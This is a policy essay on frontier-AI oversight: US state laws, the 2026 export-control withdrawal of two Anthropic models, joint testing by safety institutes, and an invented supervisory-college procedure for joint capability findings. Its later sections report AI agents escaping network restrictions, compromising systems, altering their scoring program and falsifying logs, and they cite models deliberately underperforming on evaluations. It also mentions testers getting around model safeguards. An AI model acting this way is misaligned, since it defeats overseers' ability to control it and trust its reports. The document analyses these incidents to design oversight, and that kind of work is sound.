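Three US states have their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. In California, the developer chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and must explain in the framework how it sets and tests them. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours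 in New York.

California can fine a developer that breaks the commitments in its published framework. This gives voluntary thresholds some legal force there, but it also gives developers a reason to make cautious commitments. New York is placing its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether large developers do what they have promised.

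### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber abilities. They must also design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for government review (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers would let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before its release.

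This comes closer to a capability determination than anything the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, because the government itself would decide whether a model's abilities put it in the covered group. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and while it stays classified, a foreign institute without access cannot repeat the test or question the result.

The order does not create a licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order's main provisions use the word "voluntary" and that it cites no statute that would allow compulsory approval. The site expected the courts to stop any attempt to impose compulsory approval without a legal basis.

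### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department acted before the framework was ready, using different powers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was a limited version for general use. Mythos was more capable, and Anthropic restricted access to it because of cybersecurity fears, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

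On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

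The directive did not specify the national security concern, according to an Anthropic statement reported by AP. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). If so, the dispute was at least partly about whether the safeguards worked, and testing the models' underlying abilities would not have settled it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported the wider worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might misuse advanced models.

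Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The government never published the directive, so lawyers had to work from the company's description, as Just Security did in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

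On 26 June the government let some "trusted" domestic organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, removing the licence requirements for exports, re-exports and certain transfers. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

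OpenAI faced a similar obstacle that month, though it received no public order. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government.

These two cases led several analysts to call the new system de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) described it as an involuntary approval regime, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) made a similar argument. The order is still voluntary, and the June directive rested on export controls, so the legal objection that Just Security raised still stands. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models in an afternoon has a strong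 reason to volunteer for review.

### What other countries were told

Users abroad learned of the ban from Anthropic. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer AP's questions, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Foreign customers therefore knew they had lost access, but not which danger the government had identified or how long the ban would last.

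The US is not publicly known to have warned or consulted another government, though private diplomatic conversations may have taken place. Neither AP nor Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) mentions any such contact, and no foreign authority had a formal role in imposing or lifting the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a lunch with G7 leaders in Evian on 17 June, while the models were offline, but it is not publicly known whether the leaders discussed the ban with him.

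As Anthropic described it, the directive would also have covered foreign staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Unless the unpublished text had an exception, they could not have used the models to check the American concerns. The same problem could arise before a model's release. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did stop them, a partner institute might have to wait until the American review ended.

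### Joint tests

Governments have had more success testing models jointly than deciding jointly what to do about them. In April 2024 the US and UK agreed to cooperate on testing. Their AI safety institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Before each model's release, they tested its biological and cyber abilities and its skill in software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

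In the US institute's cyber tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The US institute got around Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts. Both evaluations were short, and they compared the models with others but did not establish whether either was safe or dangerous enough to stop. Each institute also ran some of its own tests in parallel, so joint publication did not mean that both had repeated every result.

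The institutes' work with developers can still change a product without an order. In 2025 the US center found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems a user's agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

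A wider network of institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members used their first three exercises mainly to find out whether they could test in the same way:

| Exercise | What members tested | Main lesson |
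|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method could change the results |
| Early 2025 | The safeguards of two models in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language, and people had to check the automatic grading |
| July 2025 | Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, for data leaks, fraud and cyber abilities | Test settings and a close reading of the agents' steps mattered as well as the final scores |

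A simple calculation shows why settings matter. If a model succeeds at a hacking task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, an institute that allowed one attempt would record a 5% chance of success, one that allowed ten would record 40%, and one that allowed fifty would record 92%. All three could be testing the model correctly. They would need to agree on how many attempts a real attacker could make before they could apply a shared threshold consistently.

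In these exercises, the members used models that were already public, which made it easier for many countries to take part. They did not have to share an unreleased model, judge it against a common threshold or restrict it. The exercises show that institutes can compare methods, but not whether they would still share results if one country wanted to stop a release and another did not.

### The Paris Call

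The network received political support on 9 November 2026, when governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. They agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a shared public repository for them. Developers promised to support independent testing "where appropriate" and to have ways of shutting down models under their control.

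The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signers, with six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The declaration stayed open to new signers. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but left out Sakana AI without explanation.

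The text also varies between official websites. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits that word. The commitments that follow do not establish a verification procedure.

The US did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The country that most recently withdrew a frontier model therefore made no promise to share its findings. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but American restrictions still limit what they may send abroad.

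CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The signers set no shared risk limits, so two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results without either breaking a promise. They committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents. But they set no deadlines for reports and left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The common format for test results is more concrete and could make it easier to trace disagreements to the evidence.

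### Why counting operations is not enough

Governments could avoid difficult tests if the amount of computation used in training reliably showed what a model could do. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins. For a standard language model, a rough formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model posed a systemic risk because it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, but California and New York would not count it as a frontier model because their threshold is 10^26.

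The higher limit already misses important models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, but a reply pointed out that Fable and Mythos might still have used more. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these two models, which the US government withdrew in June, were above or below the states' limit.

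Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. In the third year, a developer could therefore build an equally dangerous model using far less computation than the states' limit.

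Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A lower limit would cover more models, but legislators would soon have to reduce it again if efficiency kept improving.

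A compute threshold can also cover a model with no dangerous ability, for example because its developer removed the relevant material from the training data. The threshold is still useful for choosing which models to examine first, and the EU uses it partly in this way, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can classify models below the threshold. But a regulator that relied on compute alone would not know whether a model could find security flaws or help a novice make a weapon. It would also depend on the developer for the compute figure, since companies usually keep it secret.

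OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Kaplan welcomed the discussion but warned that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack.

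## A procedure for joint decisions on AI capabilities

A bank's home and host supervisors work from the same file, to the same deadline, and know in advance who decides if they disagree. Governments that test AI models have agreed on none of these. The procedure below adapts the banking one to joint decisions on AI capabilities. Like the banking group, it is invented, and no known published proposal uses supervisory colleges for AI.

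Several writers have borrowed other parts of bank supervision. Mehta (*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, 2026) adapts six elements of Basel III, the banking standards written after the financial crisis, but leaves cooperation between countries to mutual recognition and a shared reporting format. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026) propose an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, with the power to stop certain actions. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours supervision because rigid rules would quickly become outdated.

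Suppose a developer in country A plans to offer a new model online in A, B and C but has no company in B or C. The three governments have agreed on a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it can break into well-defended computer systems without expert help. Each government has a testing institute, and together they must decide whether this model crosses the threshold.

### How AI developers differ from banks

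Supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimates with the number of borrowers who default. They would have no similar check on a finding that an AI model is harmless, because the model might be capable of an attack that nobody has tried yet. Mehta adds that AI capability has no balance sheet for auditors to examine, and that no market continuously reprices a risky developer. AI also advances over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody has a comparable tool for stopping a harmful AI system once it has spread.

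Bank supervisors who disagree over whether a risk weight should be 15% or 35% can settle on 20%. Governments have less room to compromise on whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, because it either has or it hasn't, but they have more room when choosing safeguards. Under the procedure, the three governments therefore decide together what the model can do, and each then decides what to require in its own country, subject to an agreed minimum.

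A failing subsidiary mainly hurts the country where it operates, but an AI model can harm a country where nobody uses it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could use AI to design a biological agent in one place and release it far away.

### Who benefits from delay

When bank supervisors are slow to decide, the bank stays on the standardised approach, which costs it money but protects its depositors. An AI developer is usually free to release a model unless an authority stops it, so a slow decision benefits the developer. Copying the banking procedure directly would therefore reward developers for answering questions slowly.

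Governments could reverse this by requiring clearance before release. Recent American proposals differ on whether to require it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government evaluate the most capable models before public release, but the evaluators could not block them. If the agency missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would require models to pass safety evaluations first, even if the developer planned to use them only internally. Amodei has also called for compulsory technical testing, modelled on aircraft regulation.

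OpenAI's rule protects developers from an underfunded agency that never finishes its work. But it also lets a government weaken the safeguard by cutting the agency's budget. Compulsory clearance has the opposite fault, because the agency loses little when it holds back a harmless model. Others lose revenue and research, and security teams may have to wait for a tool that would help them repair their systems.

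An illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 2% of the models that enter the procedure are dangerous, and releasing one without restrictions causes €50 billion of damage on average, however soon the review ends. Holding back any model costs its developer and users €300 million a month. If release is free until an authority objects, the expected damage is:

2% × €50 billion = €1 billion per model

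Waiting for clearance costs €0.3 billion a month, or €1.8 billion over six months. Clearance is cheaper only if the review takes less than about 3.3 months. If just 0.5% of the models were dangerous, even a one-month wait would cost slightly more than the €250 million of damage it prevented.

A third option is a restricted release while the institutes work. The developer could serve the model to vetted customers, monitor how they use it and limit its access to outside tools, but could not publish its weights, the trained numbers that someone needs to run a copy. Suppose this preserves 60% of the model's benefits and prevents 90% of the damage:

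| Rule during the review | Expected cost, one-month review | Expected cost, six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Full release unless an authority objects | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| No release before clearance | €0.3 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Restricted release | €0.22 billion | €0.82 billion |

Like the standardised approach for banks, the restricted release gives the developer a stricter but workable way to operate and a reason to help the institutes finish. It also reduces the harm if a suspicion is mistaken, since security teams could be among the first vetted customers.

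The result depends on how well the restrictions work. If they prevented only half the damage, a six-month restricted release would cost €1.22 billion, more than an unrestricted one. Nobody knows the true figures, and the damage would be smaller if the developer could withdraw a dangerous model before anyone misused it. But the case for restrictions is strong when the review is short and the damage would be hard to reverse.

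Published proposals contain parts of this idea. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress decide whether developers may release a model under interim safeguards while they appeal a decision. Mehta would impose stronger controls on models that experts have tested less. He would also allow controls to be tightened immediately after a worrying test result, without waiting for slower measures of risk.

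### Home and host without a subsidiary

An online model has no subsidiaries to show which countries are hosts, so the procedure needs another rule for identifying home and host countries. The home country could be where the developer has its main office or where the computers that run the model are located. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than models or uses, which fits the first option. The government there can question the company's managers and order them to change a model, wherever its customers are.

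The location of a developer's computers is a less stable basis for choosing the home authority, because a developer may use data centres in several countries and move work between them. Data centres are still useful for enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records and help verify that developers follow the rules. It warns that both providers and developers might move to countries with less scrutiny. In the invented procedure, the home authority is therefore the one with legal power over the developer's main operations, and countries with data centres help enforce decisions.

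The model might be available in more than a hundred countries, too many for a quick joint decision. Giving every country a vote would be fairest, since any of them could suffer an attack. Limiting the vote to the largest markets would be faster, but would exclude small countries whose hospitals or power companies rely on the model. The bank colleges' mapping offers a compromise, because it considers how important a business is to the country where it operates as well as to the banking group.

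A host country could therefore have a vote if the model had a significant number of users there or supported an essential service, and if the country had access to a competent testing institute. Small countries could share an institute. In the example, B and C meet both conditions. Governments without a vote could observe, submit evidence and receive the finding.

This doesn't solve the problem that few countries are home to leading AI developers. Many bank supervisors are the home authority for one group and a host for another, so they have a reason to treat hosts as they would like to be treated. Most governments would only be hosts in an AI procedure. They could offer A access to their markets and the skill of their testers. The UK institute has shown that foreign testers can find weaknesses a developer missed. But A would still have less to lose by ignoring hosts than those bank supervisors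 do.

### What starts the procedure

Starting the procedure when a release is planned can be too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. A procedure that started only with a public release would have missed these incidents.

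The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of danger, but it would give earlier notice. Thomas would let the government supervisor set the limit on computation, because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Developers' own early tests could identify models that were dangerous despite being trained with little computation, although a developer would have some reason to choose easy tests.

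Under the invented procedure, a developer must notify its home authority when a model exceeds the agreed amount of computation or comes close to the threshold in a short standard test. It must do so before releasing the model or letting it operate as an agent with internet access. Any member can also open a review by giving written reasons, for example after an incident.

The procedure also needs a rule for new versions, or developers would have to repeat it for every small correction. OpenAI's proposal asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. EU rules on changes to bank models suggest counting successive updates together, so that developers can't avoid a review by splitting a large change into small ones. If the threshold were a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate on an agreed set of hacking tasks, three updates that each added 4 points would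 together require a review.

### What the developer must supply

As in banking, the developer files once with the home authority, which passes the file to the others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to publish summaries of test results and a safety framework, as California and New York law already does. It would also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. These documents would be a reasonable start for the file.

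Documents alone are not enough for an independent finding. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would give auditors standard sets of documents, such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and limits. This would protect trade secrets and let auditors check whether a company followed its own procedures. But if the company's tests missed an ability, auditors who relied on these documents would probably miss it too.

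The institutes therefore need to use the model itself, including a version without safeguards. Mehta weights each hour of testing by the type of access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, an hour in which testers can retrain the model counts as 0.7, and an hour of ordinary use through an online interface counts as 0.2. If the testers were equally independent, 500 hours of ordinary use would count as 100 hours, and 150 hours with retraining would count as 105. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but a file could record access this way so that nobody mistook many hours of testing for thorough testing.

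To protect the weights, the institutes in B and C would work on the developer's computers or in a secure facility in A. They would have three days to say whether anything was missing from the file. The countdown to the deadline would start when the file was complete, and the restricted release could not begin before then, so the developer would have a good reason to submit a complete file.

### Dividing the tests

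The institutes could all run every test, or they could divide the work. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that institutes specialise in particular areas and share what they learn. Dividing the work saves time when a review covers several dangers. But if only one institute tests for hacking ability, the others will rely on its result even if it is wrong.

The hypothetical procedure lets institutes specialise in designing tests, but at least three must separately examine any capability that could put a model over a threshold. Each institute chooses its own tasks, but they agree beforehand on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the passing score. Each records its results before seeing the others', so that a small institute can't adopt a larger one's conclusion.

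Suppose each institute has an 80% chance of detecting the ability if the model has it, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three detect a real ability is:

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%

The last two columns of the table apply each rule to 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Institutes that must report the ability | Real abilities detected | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
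|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| At least two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 2 | 27 |
| At least one | 99.2% | 27.1% | Fewer than 1 | 266 |

A joint decision on a bank's risk model needs every supervisor's agreement. If every institute in the AI procedure had to agree that a model had crossed a threshold, the procedure would miss almost half of the dangerous models. If they all had to agree to clear a model, more than a quarter of the harmless models would stay restricted. Requiring unanimity can therefore be too weak or too strict, depending on what happens to a model when the institutes don't all agree.

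Requiring two institutes instead of three avoids about 8 missed models but adds 26 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 3.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. Accepting a single institute's report avoids only about 2 more misses and adds 238 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 124 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify it.

In the earlier cost example, a miss causes €50 billion of damage. If a false alarm keeps a model under restrictions for a year, at €120 million a month, it costs €1.44 billion. A miss is then about 35 times as costly, which favours the majority rule. If a threshold covers an ability that could kill millions of people, acting on one institute's report might be justified.

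### When all the testers make the same mistake

These percentages are too optimistic if the institutes' errors are related. If all three used the same tasks and the same grading software, they might always get the same result. Every voting rule would then detect 80% of real abilities and raise false alarms for 10% of harmless models, just as a single institute would.

A model can also cause a shared error by performing worse when tested. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they recognise. Suppose 10% of dangerous models hide the ability from every institute. Each institute detects eight-ninths of the others, so it still finds 80% overall:

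| Institutes that must report the ability | Detection with independent errors | Detection if 10% of dangerous models hide the ability | Detection with identical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 63.2% | 80% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| At least one | 99.2% | 89.9% | 80% |

An institute's own record would look the same in the first two cases. But under the most cautious rule, the share of dangerous models that escape detection rises from 0.8% in the first to 10.1% in the second. Adding a fourth or fifth institute that tested in the same way would not bring that share below 10%.

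The institutes therefore need different methods as well as different staff. One might give the model realistic tasks, another might retrain it to draw out abilities it had not shown, and a third might examine earlier stages of its training. They should also protect the grading from tampering by the model. In the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. If three institutes had relied on that program, their agreement would have been little evidence that their results were correct.

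This complicates the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that AI companies fund shared testing tools to make different evaluators' results comparable. Recording attempts and costs in the same way would help the three institutes understand each other, but using the same tasks and graders could lead them all to miss the same things.

### Thirty days instead of six months

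The six months that bank supervisors have would be too long for many AI models. A developer might have a better version ready before the institutes had finished with the old one. A period of 30 days would match the longest early access in the June 2026 US order:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The file is complete and the restricted release may begin |
| 3 | The institutes agree on who tests what, or A's institute decides |
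| 17 | Each institute submits its result without having seen the others' |
| 20 | They exchange results and discuss the differences |
| 25 | A's authority circulates a draft finding |
| 30 | The three authorities agree in writing, or the fallback rule applies |

This leaves only two weeks for the tests. The OpenAI incident suggests that two weeks may not be enough to understand unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July, even though they had full access to their systems.

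The institutes would therefore have to begin before day 0. The ECB asks banks for a preliminary package months before they apply, and AI institutes could also prepare early, using earlier versions of the model. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing for supervisors who follow a company all the time. Such supervisors would not have to learn within 30 days how the company works. But a permanent team may come to see problems as the company does, which is a good reason to keep outside institutes in the final review.

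A majority of the authorities could extend the review once, by another 30 days, with the restrictions still in place. After that, they would have to decide using the evidence they had. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. These figures would show whether the deadline was realistic, and whether developers were starting new models before anyone had dealt with the problems found in the previous one.

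### If the authorities do not agree

Suppose the institutes in B and C find that the model has crossed the threshold, but the institute in A finds that it has not. In banking, the home supervisor would decide, unless the EBA overruled it. A's authority could act quickly because it has power over the developer. But A would receive many of the economic gains from a release, while other countries would share the damage.

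A majority vote would use the evidence better, at least when the tests are reasonably independent. But A might refuse to join, because it has most of the leading developers and would be giving other countries control over an important industry. If each country decided for itself, A could join more easily. However, B could then restrict the model only on its own territory, and an attacker in A could still use it against computers in B.

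The invented procedure combines these rules. The institutes' majority result becomes the finding unless A's authority rejects it within ten days and publishes full reasons. During those ten days, experts from institutes with no interest in the case can mediate and give an opinion but cannot bind anyone. If A's authority still rejects the result, it decides about the model in A, while B and C may keep the model restricted in their own markets. Bank supervisors already divide power in a similar way when they disagree about extra capital.

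B and C would have some bargaining power. If the developer expected to earn €100 million a month from the model, 30% of it from B and C, a restriction there could cost it up to €30 million a month. It might accept better safeguards everywhere to avoid that loss. Two small countries that provided only 1% of its revenue would have much less influence, so hosts would gain from acting together.

### Whom the finding binds

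A finding would bind the participating governments to treat the model as having the ability, and they would apply the agreed minimum safeguards through their own laws. A could impose duties directly on the developer, but B and C would often have to act through companies they can regulate. Thomas suggests prohibiting cloud hosts, resellers and businesses from providing access to a foreign model until the competent body has certified it. Such a ban would work better on companies than on individuals, who can get around a block.

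The same finding would apply to copies and retrained versions of the model, unless a new review showed that they lacked the ability. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the safeguards by renaming the model.

A government could still act alone in an emergency. It would have to tell the other governments within a day whether it was worried about the model's abilities or its safeguards, and let their institutes keep enough access to the model to check that concern. When the US withdrew two models from foreign users in June 2026, other countries had no assurance that they would get this explanation or keep this access.

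### A procedure without a common court

No court or agency would have the authority to make A, B and C keep their promises. The EU's bank supervisors can turn to the EBA, but an AI college would at first have only its mediators and the pressure created by publishing reasons. The vote on Danske Bank is a warning that authorities may be lenient when they judge each other.

Contracts could replace part of the missing law. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the New York clearing house. When the United States had no central bank, the clearing house inspected its members in times of rumour, published the results and could suspend or expel a bank. Legislation later took over this work. AI developers could likewise sign a contract to give the institutes access and accept the restricted release. An ordinary court could enforce the contract against a developer, but the contract would not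 oblige A's government to respect a finding.

### Secrecy

Countries might refuse to share the tests that matter most. The US is building a classified cyber benchmark, and Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the American security clearances needed for sensitive tests. A's institute could keep its tasks secret and share only its result, the number of attempts and an estimate of the uncertainty. B and C could not fully check A's work, but they would run their own tests and so would not have to rely on it.

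More participants also mean more opportunities for a leak. If each institute had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among the three would be 5.9%. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers would limit the damage, unless the leak revealed instructions for a dangerous attack. GovAI points out that supervisors' access to company information could also make them targets for hackers. Each institute would need to pass a confidentiality test like the one for third-country bank supervisors, and the test should cover its actual security as well as the laws it operates under.

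### Downloadable weights

The restricted release doesn't work for a model whose weights are public. Users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, so nobody can recall it after a later finding. The developer would have to wait for clearance before publishing the weights, but could offer the model online under restrictions in the meantime.

That still leaves models from developers outside the procedure. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once a model's weights are public, there is no company where a supervisor can be stationed. Thomas proposes a public register of open-weight models that have passed tests. Businesses could use a registered model if they declared that they had not weakened its safeguards. The institutes in B and C could share the cost of testing for such a register. The register would reduce ordinary commercial use of dangerous models,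 but a criminal group could ignore it.

### Rivalry between the US and China

A procedure that included only one of the two leading AI powers might slow that country's developers while the other country's continued. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that democracies feel they can slow down only so far because they want to keep their lead over China. Thomas thinks the US Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for American models or test an American model's hacking skills, and he agrees with that refusal.

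The short deadline and restricted release reduce the developer's competitive disadvantage, because it can keep improving the model and earn money from vetted customers. The procedure could also begin without both powers. Mehta argues that common minimum standards in the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter companies from moving to places with weaker rules. If the US stayed out as well, the other members could still compare results on models sold in their markets, but would have little influence over how companies developed them.

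China and the US might later agree to something narrower, such as warning each other about AI agents that had escaped from a test. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure, so the example is better evidence that rivals can cooperate than that any particular design would work.

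### Other ways to decide

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions, which range from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce restrictions. Four alternatives bear most directly on the dispute between A and B:

| Arrangement | Who judges the model from A | What B can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented joint procedure | Institutes in A, B and C | Vote on the finding and restrict the model in B |
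| One international supervisor | The international supervisor | Use whatever vote or appeal its rules provide |
| Recognition of foreign findings | A's institute | Suspend or leave the agreement |
| Certification of jurisdictions | A's regulator | Argue that A's regulation no longer meets the standard |
| Supervised self-regulation in A | An industry-funded body in A | Object from outside |

A single supervisor would remove the need for agreement between national authorities, as the ECB did for many banks. It would also need the most power, and A would have to share its companies' secrets with an international body and obey its decisions. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency with the easier task of harmonising and monitoring national systems. It could make A's and B's regulators more alike without deciding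 every case for them.

Recognition is much quicker. Google suggests that foreign governments with US reciprocity agreements automatically accept models that its proposed American regulator has verified. The long-term solution Thomas describes is more balanced, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. This avoids repeated tests, but the home country makes the final decision without input from hosts. In the voting example, B would depend on one institute that misses a fifth of dangerous models and might be under pressure from its own government to approve them.

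Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries, leaving national regulators to deal with individual companies. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and stop exporting specialised chips to it. A country might have to enforce these rules to keep its own certificate, which would discourage members from ignoring violations. Because only national regulators would see company secrets, the proposal would avoid some of the problems of joint testing.

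However, certification covers A's whole regulatory system. If A's regulator were well run but still misjudged one model, B could respond only by challenging the system. The trade penalty could also be too severe to be a credible threat against a country with most of the leading developers. Certification might work better as a requirement for joining the joint procedure, since B would then know that A's institute had competent staff and enough independence.

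The proposals for supervised self-regulation come mainly from the US. They would create an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a government agency's supervision. Thomas proposed one in April 2026, and Google did so in June. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the idea, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that the White House was reviewing.

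An industry-funded body could solve the staffing problem that has slowed the approval of bank models. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which such a body could pay more easily than a government agency. To limit companies' influence, most of the board would be independent, as at FINRA, where 12 public members sit with 10 from industry. A developer could appeal the body's decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

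The Cato Institute doubts that such a body would stay private for long. American securities exchanges had considerable freedom to regulate themselves after 1934, but gaps in their work led Congress to expand the government's powers in 1975. The institute prefers separate evaluators for different dangers, with the government keeping the power to block a model. That division would suit a joint procedure too, because B's cyber specialists could work directly with A's.

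Under Thomas's plan, foreign companies would have to follow the American body's rules without a vote, and foreign governments would have no role in its findings. Such a body could still serve as A's testing institute. B and C would examine the same model, and A's government would remain responsible for accepting or rejecting the joint finding. For minor updates, the three countries could recognise the body's results and save their own testers for models close to a threshold.
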